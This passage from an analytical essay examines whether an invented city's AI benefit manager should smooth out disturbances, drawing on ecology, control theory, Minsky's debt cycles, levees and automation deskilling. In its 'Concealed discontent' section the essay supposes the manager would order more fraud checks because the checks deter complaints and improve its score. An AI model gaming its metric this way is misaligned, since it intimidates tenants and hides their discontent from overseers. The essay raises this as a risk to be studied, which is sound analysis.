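Some ecosystems, especially lakes, probably have real thresholds, but nobody should assume a system has one without evidence from that system. The field data don't refute the lake model, but they do mean that its result can't be treated as a general law.

### Does disturbance preserve variety?

The brittleness argument also assumes that disturbance keeps a system varied. The best-known form of this idea in ecology is the intermediate disturbance hypothesis. It holds that a habitat has the most species when disturbance is moderately frequent, because the strongest competitor takes over when disturbance is too rare and only the hardiest species survive when it is too frequent.

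In 2013 the ecologist Jeremy Fox argued that ecologists should abandon the intermediate disturbance hypothesis. Reviews had found the predicted peak in diversity in fewer than a fifth of studies. Fox also argued that the usual explanations for the peak fail, because slowing competition does not change which species wins. Suppose one grass grows by 10 per cent a year and another by 7 per cent, and a fire each year kills 5 per cent of both. Both grow more slowly, but the first still gains on the second by 2.8 per cent a year, as it did without the fires. In a reply the same year, Douglas Sheil and David Burslem defended an older version of the hypothesis, in which disturbance opens new ground for species that spread quickly but compete poorly.

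Disturbance can therefore preserve variety, but only if it harms the leading competitor more than the others or gives the others room to grow. If the yearly fire killed 8 per cent of the faster grass and 5 per cent of the slower one, the slower one's share would grow. Holling's grassland meets this condition because the wild herds ate most heavily from the grasses that were outcompeting the rest. Many social disturbances would not meet it. A sudden rent rise, for example, might drive out small landlords and leave the largest with more of the market. Tolerating it would then reduce the variety that the argument is meant to protect.

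### The dispute over dry rangelands

In 1999 Andrew Illius and Tim O'Connor disputed the idea that where rain is erratic, droughts kill so many animals that herds never grow large enough to damage the land. That idea had made dry pastures the standard example of nonequilibrium ecology. Illius and O'Connor argued that herds depend on key resources, such as wetter patches that still have forage in the dry season. Those patches determine how many animals survive, and the survivors can overgraze the rest of the range when the rain returns.

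Henrik von Wehrden and colleagues tested the nonequilibrium claim in 2012 by comparing 58 published studies from around the world. They found no general degradation from grazing where annual rainfall varied by more than about 33 per cent of its average. Degradation occurred almost entirely where rainfall was steadier, or near permanent water or key resources.

The two results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Erratic rain protects the land in the driest places, as the nonequilibrium ecologists said, and a reliable supply of food or water removes that protection, as Illius and O'Connor said. This is some of the best field evidence for a link between steadiness and damage. But it compares different places rather than following one place as someone makes conditions there steadier, and land with steadier rain may have more livestock for other reasons. The protection is also grim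 because it works by starving animals, and the equivalent in a benefit office would be households losing their homes.

### If thresholds are uncommon

Much of the case against smoothing holds even if the system has no thresholds. Bode's integral applies with or without them, so a manager that suppresses month-to-month changes by feedback will still make some longer swings larger. A household can usually borrow to cover one month's shortfall, but a year of smaller shortfalls may use up its savings. Without thresholds, though, the harm would be gradual and mostly reversible, so the city could weigh it against the benefits of smoothing and would have no special reason to fear collapse.

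Institutions also have thresholds that people write down, which ecosystems lack. A lease may allow eviction after a stated number of missed payments, a loan may fall due when a landlord's income drops below a set level, and a reserve fund runs out at a known sum. The ecological surveys can't be used to estimate how common these thresholds are. A city can find many of them by reading contracts, which is easier than finding a lake's tipping point, and it can sometimes change them.

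Smoothing can be a bad choice even if the threshold probably doesn't exist, as long as crossing it would be expensive enough. Suppose smoothing is worth £1 million a year to the city, and exhausting the reserves would cost £100 million if it drove landlords out for good. In the worked example, smoothing raised the chance of exhausting the reserves by about 8 percentage points a year, so if landlords would leave, its expected cost in the first year is about £8 million. That is eight times the benefit, so the city should leave the monthly swings alone if it thinks the chance that landlords would leave is more than about one in eight.

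## What a manager cannot learn from a quiet system

After five quiet years, the invented city would need to know how its landlords would react to a bad one, but it has no record of this because its AI manager has prevented bad years. The records it does have may not even show whether the manager's everyday measures work, for a reason economists usually explain with a thermostat.

### Friedman's thermostat

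Let $y$ be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, $d$ the effect of the weather and $u$ the effect of the heating, all in degrees:

$$y = d + u$$

A perfect thermostat adjusts the heating to cancel the effect of the weather ($u = -d$), so the room's temperature stays constant ($y = 0$). The records therefore contain no link between the room's temperature and either the heating or the weather, even if the heating ran all winter. The only visible pattern is that the heating goes up when it gets colder outside. Someone who had never heard of thermostats might conclude that the heating does nothing and turn it off.

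If control is perfect, recording the weather does not help an analyst learn how strongly weather and heating affect the temperature. Suppose the analyst fits the equation $y = \alpha d + \beta u$, where $y$ is the temperature's deviation from its target, $d$ is the weather, $u$ is the heating, and both coefficients are really 1. Perfect control sets $u = -d$ and keeps $y$ at 0, so the equation reduces to $(\alpha - \beta)d = 0$, which holds whenever the coefficients are equal. The records fit just as well if heating and weather both have no effect, or both have fifty times their true effect.

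The example is named after Milton Friedman, but Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, used the comparison only to praise the US Federal Reserve, and others drew the statistical lesson. His figures illustrate it. From 1988 to 1997, while money was changing hands faster and faster, the Fed held growth in the money supply to 3.2 per cent a year. When money began changing hands more slowly, the Fed raised growth to 7.5 per cent. Inflation stayed fairly low and steady throughout. Anyone who compared only money growth with inflation would think that money hardly mattered, which is the opposite of what Friedman believed.

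More data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because a good controller keeps removing the correlation between its output and the variable it controls. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple control system over a million time steps. The controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it was controlling and −0.999 with the disturbance, which it did not affect.

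### Retraining on calm records

In the benefit office, $d$ could be the extra complaints that rent rises would cause, and $u$ the change in complaints that emergency grants cause. Suppose the manager gives out £500,000 in grants in months when rents jump and £100,000 in other months, and about 100 tenants complain every month. If the city retrains the manager on these records alone, the new model will estimate that the extra £400,000 prevents no complaints. Because grants cost money, the manager then cuts them, and complaints surge at the next rent rise.

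Imperfect control makes this easier to avoid. Suppose the thermostat makes random slips, so that $u = -d + e$. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference*, a 2021 exercise in statistics, shows that an analyst who has recorded the weather can then recover both effects, because on some days the heating is slightly too high or too low for the weather. Without a record of the weather, the estimated effect of heating is

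$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(d) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If the weather has a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the slips have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the estimate is about 0.01, but the true value is 1.

Good control also makes learning slow. Suppose other random influences change the room's temperature by about 1 degree. With a full weather record, estimating the effect of heating to within about 10 per cent takes 400 days if the slips are 0.5 degrees, but 40,000 days, or more than a century, if they are 0.05 degrees.

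Washington Monthly disputes this remedy with the example of a driver who keeps a car's speed constant by pressing the pedal harder on hills. It argues that an analyst who relies on imperfect control measures only the driver's forecast errors. The remedy works if the slips in control are arbitrary, like those of a sticky valve, but not if they are responses to something missing from the records. For example, the AI manager might read tenants' messages and send grants to those who sound desperate. If the training data leave out the messages, grants will appear linked to trouble, and the model will underestimate how much they help. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) describes the same bias in neural networks that learn from a system while a controller is running it.

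Hospitals have a version of this problem with risk scores, which predict how likely a patient is to fall ill or die and so prompt doctors to act. If the treatment works, the prediction stops being accurate, as *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when someone keeps retraining a score without allowing for this. It finds that the scores can end up predicting their own effect or alternate between two values indefinitely, and that performance can get worse even as the methods for fitting the model improve.

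The same alternation can occur in the benefit office. Suppose 40 per cent of a group of tenants fall into arrears without help and 10 per cent with it, and the office helps any group whose predicted risk is above 20 per cent. The original model predicts 40 per cent, so the office helps and only 10 per cent fall into arrears. The model retrained on that result predicts 10 per cent, so the office withdraws its help and the rate returns to 40 per cent. The next retraining restores the help, and the cycle repeats, so every second version of the model leaves these tenants without help.

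Retraining can also entrench a mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts a 9 per cent chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors do not use a blood-oxygenating machine for anyone with less than a 10 per cent chance, so the patient dies. The next version of the model is trained on such deaths and predicts an even lower chance of survival for these patients.

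### Persistent excitation and bursting

Adaptive controllers update their model of a system while they run it. Engineers have known since the 1970s that such a controller needs varied signals to learn the right model, a condition they call persistent excitation. Let $\phi_k$ be the list of signals it learns from at step $k$. There must be some window length $T$ and some positive number $\alpha$ such that, for every starting point $t$,

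$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+T} \phi_k \phi_k^{\top} \ge \alpha I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This means that every weighted combination of the signals has to keep moving away from zero by some minimum amount. A perfect thermostat breaks the condition because the sum of heating and weather is always zero. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, add that the variation should be large relative to the disturbances if it is to keep the controller stable.

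Without enough variation, an adaptive controller can run quietly for a long time and then suddenly lose control. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, analysed this behaviour, known as bursting. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain it with a small system. In a simple version, monthly spending $y$ has a target of 1 and follows

$$y_{k+1} = y_k + u_k, \qquad u_k = -\theta_1 y_k + \theta_2$$

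where the controller has to learn $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The best value for both is 1, which brings spending back to target in a single step.

1. **Quiet.** Spending settles at 1. It will stay there whenever $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are equal, so the data can no longer distinguish the correct pair, 1 and 1, from 2 and 2.
2. **Drift.** Small disturbances nudge the learned values. As long as the two stay nearly equal, spending remains close to target and nothing reveals the drift.
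3. **Instability.** Each step multiplies any deviation from target by $1 - \theta_1$. Once both values reach 2.2, the multiplier is −1.2, so an overspend of 0.01 becomes an underspend of 0.012, then a larger overspend. After about 25 steps the swings are as large as the whole budget.
4. **Relearning.** These swings provide the varied data that the controller lacked. It finds values that work, and spending settles down.
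5. **Quiet again.** The data lose their variety and the drift can resume.

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that for a wide class of learning rules, arbitrarily small disturbances can cause bursts in the worst case, and the bursts do not shrink as the disturbances do. Their size depends on the range of possible parameter values and on how large the signals get. A controller that ignores small errors does better if the system is fixed, but it loses this protection if the system slowly changes, because the learning rule cannot detect the change while signals are quiet. The proof does not show how often bursts would happen in practice.

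Many AI managers do not update after every observation, and one with fixed parameters can't burst in this way. But the housing market can still change, and a city that retrained its manager every year could go through the same cycle more slowly. Annaswamy and Fradkov warn that a neural network controller trained thoroughly under one set of conditions is highly prone to bursting when those conditions change unexpectedly.

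### Early-warning signals

Near many thresholds, a system takes longer to recover from small shocks. Ecologists call this critical slowing down and use it as an early warning. Let $c$ be the share of one year's deviation that carries over to the next, and let $e_t$ be that year's shock:

$$x_{t+1} = c\,x_t + e_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{1-c^2}$$

With a carry-over of 0.5, nine-tenths of a shock fades in a little over three years, and the variance of $x$ is 1.33 times that of the shocks. With a carry-over of 0.9, the same recovery takes 22 years and the variance is 5.26 times that of the shocks. If the variance quadruples, the system may be approaching a threshold.

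A team led by Stephen Carpenter gradually added largemouth bass to Peter Lake in Michigan to change its food web. In 2011 they reported that warning signs of the change had appeared more than a year before it was complete.

A manager that holds variance down hides the warning signal, which Carpenter and colleagues list among the drawbacks of smoothing. Suppose the manager corrects half of each year's deviation, so that the carry-over becomes $c - 0.5$. When the underlying carry-over $c$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises only from 1 to 1.19. With 50 years of data, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. If the manager adjusts its corrections to cancel all of the carry-over, the variance does not rise at all. The warning then appears in the corrections themselves, whose variance more than triples, from 0.25 to 0.81. A city could still see it by recording the manager's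 corrections as well as the results.

Early-warning signals can also fail even when no manager is hiding them. García Cantú Ros and colleagues note that variance is unreliable if the size of the shocks changes over time. Doubling the size of the shocks alone quadruples the variance, which produces a false alarm. If the shocks halve while the carry-over rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance stays at about 1.3 and gives no warning. The correlation between one year and the next would distinguish these cases, but estimating it well takes a long record.

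Some shifts happen without warning. One very large shock can push a system over a threshold it was not approaching. In 2010, Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham described ecological models that shift without any of the usual signs. In the benefit office's original model, too, recovery from small mishaps barely slows as the threshold gets closer. A system can also pass a threshold before anyone notices. In the simulations by García Cantú Ros and colleagues, the shift came some time after conditions had passed the critical point.

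Warning signs of collapse may seem more reliable than they are. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a threshold and selected the ones that collapsed by chance. Many of these seemed to show warning signs beforehand. Studies that look only at systems known to have collapsed will therefore overstate how well the signs work. A manager that suppresses these signs deprives a city of a useful but unreliable warning.

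### Concealed discontent

People can also hide what they think, so a quiet society is harder to read than a quiet lake. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for when people misrepresent their wishes because they fear the consequences of honesty. In an article on the East European revolutions of 1989, Kuran imagined ten people who will each oppose the government openly once a certain share of the population already does. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. Only the person with a threshold of 0 speaks out, because one person is 10 per cent of the group and everyone else needs at least 20.

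Then someone with a threshold of 20 has an unpleasant encounter at a ministry, and their threshold falls to 10. That person joins, which brings opposition to 20 per cent. The others follow one by one until nine of the ten are in open opposition. Before the encounter, public opposition would have been steady at 10 per cent, just as it would in a society where the other nine were perfectly content. When East Germans were later surveyed about whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

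An AI system trained on how people behave under repression learns what they are willing to show. Repression therefore makes the data a government needs to train its AI less informative, a problem the political scientist Eddie Yang calls the digital dictator's dilemma. Yang tested this with Chinese censorship data and an AI system that learned to censor. The system's accuracy fell as existing repression increased, and it fell further during crises, when people were more open about their views. More data did not easily fix this, although information from freer societies helped.

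Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This is good evidence that surveillance can suppress protest, but a government cannot tell from the drop in unrest alone whether people have become more content or more afraid.

In the invented benefit office, the same AI manager receives complaints and decides which claims to check for fraud. The office does not punish dissent, but if tenants come to believe that complaining leads to a check, fewer will complain, whether or not they are right. Fewer complaints improve the manager's score, so if it detects that complaints fall after a round of checks, it has a reason to order more checks.

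### Simulation, probes and richer data

An AI manager can also learn from other cities' records, and if it is built on a language model, it has probably read a good deal about housing benefit. It would therefore be unlikely to believe that grants do nothing, even if it found no effect in its own office's records. It would still need local data to estimate how many complaints £100,000 of grants prevents in this city. Anonymous surveys could uncover some of the discontent that tenants hide, if tenants trust whoever runs the surveys. But nobody has data on how these landlords would behave in a crisis that has never happened, and even the landlords can only guess.

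Old records also become less useful when the controller changes. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill where data gathered under the original controllers were poorly suited to building the model a new controller needed. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, discusses the more general idea that a model learned from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers.

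Simulation lets the city test many bad years without harming tenants. It can reveal consequences nobody had worked out, such as how quickly a payment system failure would exhaust the reserves. But a simulator fitted only to records from calm periods has the thermostat problem too, and its accuracy on ordinary days is weak evidence that it will be accurate in a bad year. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), a model built from data gathered without feedback can have a small prediction error and still perform very poorly in the conditions that matter for control.

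Data gathered under control can still be valuable. *Offline accuracy is not enough* (2026) reports on a neural network that helped to calm turbulence near a wall in a simulated flow. The network was accurate on stored data but unstable when it took part in control. The researchers added a constraint to stabilise it, then retrained it on data from the flow it was controlling, which brought its performance close to that of the method it had learned from. These data were probably useful partly because the flow stayed turbulent, and so varied, even under control. A benefit office where spending and complaints stayed level would produce much less informative data.

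A manager can address the problem more directly with small, deliberate probes. The office could make grants slightly larger or smaller at random, which would provide the arbitrary slips that a perfect thermostat lacks. For hospital risk scores, *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes withholding the score from a group of patients and training the next version on them. The hospital has to create this group on purpose. It can't use patients who were scored but not treated instead, since the score may have influenced the decision not to treat them.

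Probes have drawbacks. Patients in the holdout group lose whatever benefit the score would have brought. Mobile wireless systems constantly lose capacity to probes, because every packet includes a sequence that carries no information and only keeps the receiver's model up to date. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* calls this loss serious, but the systems stop working without the sequence.

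A probe also has to last long enough to reveal the response being studied. Giacomelli, Klädtke and colleagues (2026), in *When Persistency is not Exciting in Data-Driven Predictive Control*, built controllers from data that passed the standard test for sufficient variety but covered too narrow a range of frequencies, and the controllers failed to follow their targets. In the benefit office, a manager that changed grants at random from month to month would learn how quickly complaints respond, but very little about how landlords react to years of late payment.

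Small probes can detect an approaching threshold if recovery slows down near it. They work better than natural shocks because the city knows the size of each probe and won't mistake a larger shock for a slower recovery. If recovery does not slow down, as in the benefit office's original model, small probes reveal almost nothing about the threshold. To learn more, the city would have to let arrears grow until landlords were close to leaving, without knowing in advance how close they were.

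## How people and institutions change when disturbances stop

An AI manager that prevents bad years also changes the people who live under it. Landlords who have had five years of steady rent can borrow more against it. Staff who never face an emergency get no practice at handling one. Some of the evidence for such changes is causal, but much of it comes from fisheries, hospitals and river valleys, and applies to an AI manager only by analogy.

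### The pathology of command and control

Ecologists first described the problem in agencies that manage forests and fisheries. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, argued that a system loses resilience when managers reduce its natural variation. In their account, control works well at first. The agency then loses sight of its original purpose, drops research and monitoring, and concentrates on making its control more efficient. Companies invest as if the control will last, and once they depend on it, they demand more of it. Meanwhile the ecosystem changes, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a crisis.

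In *The Pathology of Command and Control*, Cox (2016) combined this account with work by the political scientist James Scott and the anthropologist James Acheson. All three sources had explained the theory in ordinary prose, so readers could disagree about what it predicted. Cox redrew it as four causal paths. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented benefit office.

| Path | What happens | In the benefit office |
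|---|---|---|
| Enabling | A central authority relies on confident experts, and the people affected have little power to object | The council and its contractor choose the score without asking tenants |
| Panacea | The authority applies one solution everywhere, and it fits some places badly | Students who move every year get the same reassessment schedule as pensioners who never move |
| Suppression | Managers simplify the system to raise one output and lose functions they did not measure | The council cuts the caseworkers who used to talk landlords out of evictions |
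| Lock-in | Managers treat each new symptom with more control | Landlords start to leave, and the manager pays them bonuses to stay |

Only the suppression path matches the brittleness argument. A uniform rule can be wrong for a place from the first day, even if it doesn't reduce anyone's variability. Lock-in explains why managers keep a policy despite its problems. In an example Cox takes from Scott, German foresters planted a single species of conifer for timber and lost much of the forest's wildlife. They put up nest boxes for the birds and had schoolchildren tend transplanted ant colonies, but they kept planting the same conifer.

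Cox also makes the good counter-argument that pursuing one narrow goal can preserve everything the goal depends on. Much of the US Endangered Species Act is based on this idea, since people have to look after a species' habitat to save it. If the benefit office's only goal were that no tenant should lose their home, its manager would have to pay attention to arrears, landlords and the payment system. Flat spending is a worse goal because it doesn't depend on any of these in the short run.

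The theory also doesn't imply that less central control would be better. Cox points out that local communities also choose quick technical fixes, that large companies simplify as much as governments do, and that people can use up a shared resource that nobody controls. Cox wanted to make the theory testable but did not test it. The earlier works illustrate it mostly with failures, so they can't show how often central control fails.

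### New Brunswick's forest and the Pacific salmon

The two cases that Holling found most instructive both began with success. In the 1950s the Canadian province of New Brunswick began spraying its forests from aircraft to kill the spruce budworm. The spraying saved trees, and companies built more pulp mills to use the wood. But spraying also preserved enough foliage over large areas to feed a moderate infestation that never ended. The forest became more uniform, and if spraying had failed, the outbreak would have been worse than any before. Costs rose with the price of oil and with public concern about pesticides' effects on health. Agency staff still believed they had the budworm under control and that there was plenty of wood.

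In the late 1970s a forest inventory showed that there would not be enough wood for the existing mills, as researchers' models had predicted. The province passed a law that restructured logging licences and forest policy, and gave local companies more freedom within regional goals. The policy also came to include environmental and recreational aims. Holling had thought in the early 1970s that this kind of pathology just got worse, but by the 1980s he saw it as a phase that a crisis could end.

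A report revealed the crisis in New Brunswick without anyone having to let the forest die, so the case supports counting trees at least as much as it supports tolerating budworm. It also fits poorly with the claim that successful agencies stop monitoring, because someone was still doing an inventory. An AI manager could make this kind of monitoring much cheaper, but if a city scores it only on spending and complaints, it has no reason to count anything else. The case is also weak evidence about how much harm the spraying did, since Holling blames the shortage partly on past logging.

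On the Pacific coast of North America, hatcheries made salmon catches larger and more predictable. Commercial and sport fishing expanded, and the extra fishing wiped out many of the less productive wild stocks. Suppose, for example, that each spawning fish leaves two returning adults in a wild stock and five in a hatchery stock. The wild stock can replace itself if boats catch up to 50 per cent of the adults, and the hatchery stock can do so up to 80 per cent. Boats catch the same share of both because the two stocks swim together. If that share is 70 per cent, the wild stock shrinks by 40 per cent each generation, and less than 8 per cent of it is left after five generations. The total catch need not fall, because hatchery fish are plentiful.

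The fishing industry then depended on a few hatchery stocks, whose productivity began to decline as ocean conditions changed. Holling attributes the damage to the investment that steadier catches attracted. If the number of boats had stayed the same, the hatcheries might have been a clear improvement.

### Borrowing in calm periods

The economist Hyman Minsky thought that calm has a similar effect on debt. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) divides borrowers into three types. Hedge borrowers can pay the interest and repay the loan from their income. Speculative borrowers can pay the interest but need a new loan when the old one falls due. Ponzi borrowers cannot pay the interest from their income, so they must borrow more or sell assets.

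Suppose three landlords in the invented city each earn £9,000 a year from rent after costs, and the interest rate is 5 per cent.

| Loan | Yearly interest | Yearly payment to clear the loan in 20 years | Type | If income falls by 10% to £8,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £90,000 | £4,500 | £7,200 | Hedge | Still hedge |
| £170,000 | £8,500 | £13,600 | Speculative | Becomes Ponzi |
| £200,000 | £10,000 | £16,000 | Ponzi | Yearly shortfall rises from £1,000 to £1,900 |

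Minsky claims that long prosperity moves an economy from hedge borrowers towards speculative and Ponzi borrowers. When most borrowers are hedge borrowers, the economy tends to correct itself. When many are speculative or Ponzi borrowers, a small fall in income or rise in interest rates forces them to sell assets, asset prices collapse, and others have to sell too. Debt builds up like fuel in a forest, except that people choose to add it because times are calm. The Levy Economics Institute's *Minsky Crisis* adds that if the government cushions the crash, it rewards the risk-taking that caused the crash, and another boom follows.

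If an AI manager ended late rent payments in a city, a bank would have good reason to offer a landlord there a bigger loan. A landlord who took it would be less able to cope with a month when the payment system failed.

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested Minsky's idea on 60 countries, with up to 211 years of data and 259 banking crises. They measured each year's volatility as the standard deviation of monthly stock returns after inflation. What counts as normal volatility differs between countries and drifts over decades, so they estimated a trend for each country, using only past data, and separated unusually high volatility from unusually low. In simplified form, they then fitted

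$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b_H H + b_L L + \text{controls}$$

where $P$ is the chance that a banking crisis starts in a given year, and $H$ and $L$ are how far volatility was above and below its trend, on average, over the previous five years. The controls included income, inflation, public debt, political institutions and recent crises.

With these controls, the level of volatility did not predict crises, but unusually low volatility did. For each percentage point that volatility was below trend, the chance of a crisis was about one percentage point higher. That is a large increase, since a typical rich country has had a banking crisis only once every 37 years, or 2.7 per cent a year. The effect was 0.64 points when the researchers looked back one year, 1.01 points for five years and 0.84 points for ten. They suggest that people trust calm only after it has lasted a few years, and that after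 a very long time it no longer seems unusual and stops encouraging extra risk. In shorter data sets, lending and bank leverage rose after calm periods, as they should if Minsky is right.

This is the best long-run evidence that calm in a human institution precedes collapse, but it doesn't show that calm causes collapse. A lending boom could both push up share prices smoothly and lead to a crisis. The results also don't show that calm is more dangerous than turbulence, because the estimated effect of high volatility was too imprecise to distinguish from the effect of low volatility.

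One period in the study's history doesn't fit the brittleness argument well. From 1949 to 1972, governments regulated finance heavily and restricted the movement of money between countries. Volatility fell, yet rich countries had hardly any banking crises, probably because the same rules that kept markets calm also limited how much banks could lend. A benefit office can steady landlords' incomes but can't limit what they borrow, so the city would have more reason to worry than those governments did.

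### Building behind levees

The geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that levees (flood embankments) can increase flood losses. A levee keeps out small floods, so people build on the land behind it, and a flood big enough to overtop the levee then destroys more. This became known as the levee effect.

A levee is harmful on average only if it leads to a very large amount of new building behind it. If a levee reduces the chance of a flood from one in 10 a year to one in 100, expected damage falls unless the value of the property behind it rises more than tenfold. Meng Ding and colleagues found in 2023 that towns and cities in the United States spread over flood plains 62 per cent faster after a levee was built, while growth in the surrounding counties sped up by 29 per cent. If building would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year, growing 62 per cent faster raises that to 3.24 per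 cent, and the extra growth would take about 190 years to cancel the protection. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, since engineers tend to build levees where they expect towns to expand.

Although the expected damage is the same, it now comes in rare floods that each destroy far more. A town may be able to recover from ten small floods but not from one that destroys everything. Flood protection also seems to change how people respond to floods. In 2018 Johanna Mård and colleagues used satellite images of lights at night to track how close people lived to rivers. They found that people tended to move away from rivers after a damaging flood in countries with little flood protection, but not in well-protected countries.

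The Netherlands is a partial exception to the levee effect. After a storm surge killed more than 1,800 people there in 1953, the country built some of the strongest sea defences in the world. Heavy building accompanied this protection, and millions of people now live and work behind the defences, many below sea level. No comparable disaster has followed in over 70 years, but that is weak evidence of safety when the strongest defences are meant to fail less than once in thousands of years. Dutch law ties the strength of the defences to the lives and property behind them, and sets a target of keeping each resident's chance of dying in a flood below one in 100,000 a year by 2050. This approach avoids the worst part of the levee effect because the country measures the growing exposure and pays for more protection.

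### Skills that people stop using

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how people who supervise a reliable machine get out of practice because it handles the ordinary cases, yet still have to take over in the hard ones. If the benefit office's payment system failed after ten years under an AI manager, the staff might never have processed a surge of claims by hand.

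The most direct evidence on whether working with AI weakens skills comes from doctors who use it to look for growths in the bowel. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems draw a box around anything suspicious on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. In these examinations, the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study in detail.

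If the rate had not changed, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study compared two periods, and the patients differed somewhat between them. It did not assign doctors to use AI or avoid it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed.

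A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
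| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. The trial was precise enough to make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted different things and some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations at the end. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so doctors may look less carefully while they can rely on AI and recover once it is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital, but less so for a benefit office whose AI fails without warning, because the staff would need their skills that same day.

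*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors for three years at a Japanese hospital with AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about these results, points out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas than those working with it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, AI can lower performance while it is running, even though the usual detection score goes up. But the patients were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in unrecorded ways.

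Even if the Polish loss is real, a hospital could still find more adenomas overall by using AI. Zhou cites 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent, a gain of 8 points. If doctors lose 6 points whenever the AI is off, the hospital gains overall as long as it uses AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different patients. A benefit office would use its AI nearly all the time, so on average it would gain too. Its losses would all come during the failure, when mistakes would do the most harm.

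The comparison with the office is also loose because the doctors kept examining patients every day, while clerks whose AI manager handles every surge would get no practice. Airline pilots are a closer match, because the autopilot does most of their flying. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. Their hands-on flying was mostly intact, but they often had trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. This suggests that clerks might still remember how to make a payment but struggle to decide whom to pay first.

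### Practice with trivial rules

Small disturbances may also give people practice at enforcing rules. Raphael Köster and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 with software agents that learned by trial and error to gather berries in a simulated world. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the poison acted so slowly that the agents had trouble learning what had made them ill.

In one version, eating that berry was taboo. An agent that ate it became visibly marked, and others earned a reward for punishing it. The agents learned to avoid the poison sooner than they did without the taboo. In another version, eating a certain harmless berry was also taboo. This second rule had no benefit of its own and made the agents lose food, yet the group did better overall. With more violations to punish, agents learned to enforce rules earlier, and others then learned to obey them, including the taboo on the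 poisonous berry.

This is clear causal evidence within the simulation, because the researchers changed only the rules, but it is a limited analogy for human institutions. The agents started with no skills, so the experiment studied how they learn to enforce rules. It didn't test whether they lose that ability when violations stop. The researchers also built in the reward for punishing offenders.

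The result also supports tolerating disturbance less strongly than it may appear to, because the extra practice came from a rule whose violation hurt nobody. If an institution needs practice, it may be able to get it from drills. The city could switch off the AI manager for one ordinary day each quarter and have staff process real claims by hand. That would cost some money and cause some delays, but no tenant would have to fall into arrears.

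### Many institutions, one model

Calm can also reduce variety across institutions. If one city has five excellent years under an AI manager, other cities will want to buy the same system. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) note in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that a few frontier models already dominate AI. When many institutions rely on the same model, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop.

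Suppose ten cities each have an AI manager with a 5 per cent chance of failing badly in any year. The average number of failures is 0.5 per year, whether the cities all use the same model or ten different ones. Now suppose a national landlord can survive missed payments in up to four cities but goes bankrupt if five or more fail in the same year. The landlord would go bankrupt about once in 16,000 years if the failures are independent, but once in 20 years if all ten cities use one model and it fails everywhere at once.

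The shared model might be better than the ones it replaces. If its chance of failure is only 1 per cent a year, there are a fifth as many failures, but the landlord still goes bankrupt about once a century. If several cities failing together does no more damage than the same failures at separate times, the better model is the right choice. Monoculture, like a large store of fuel, is therefore dangerous only when damage rises faster than the number of failures.

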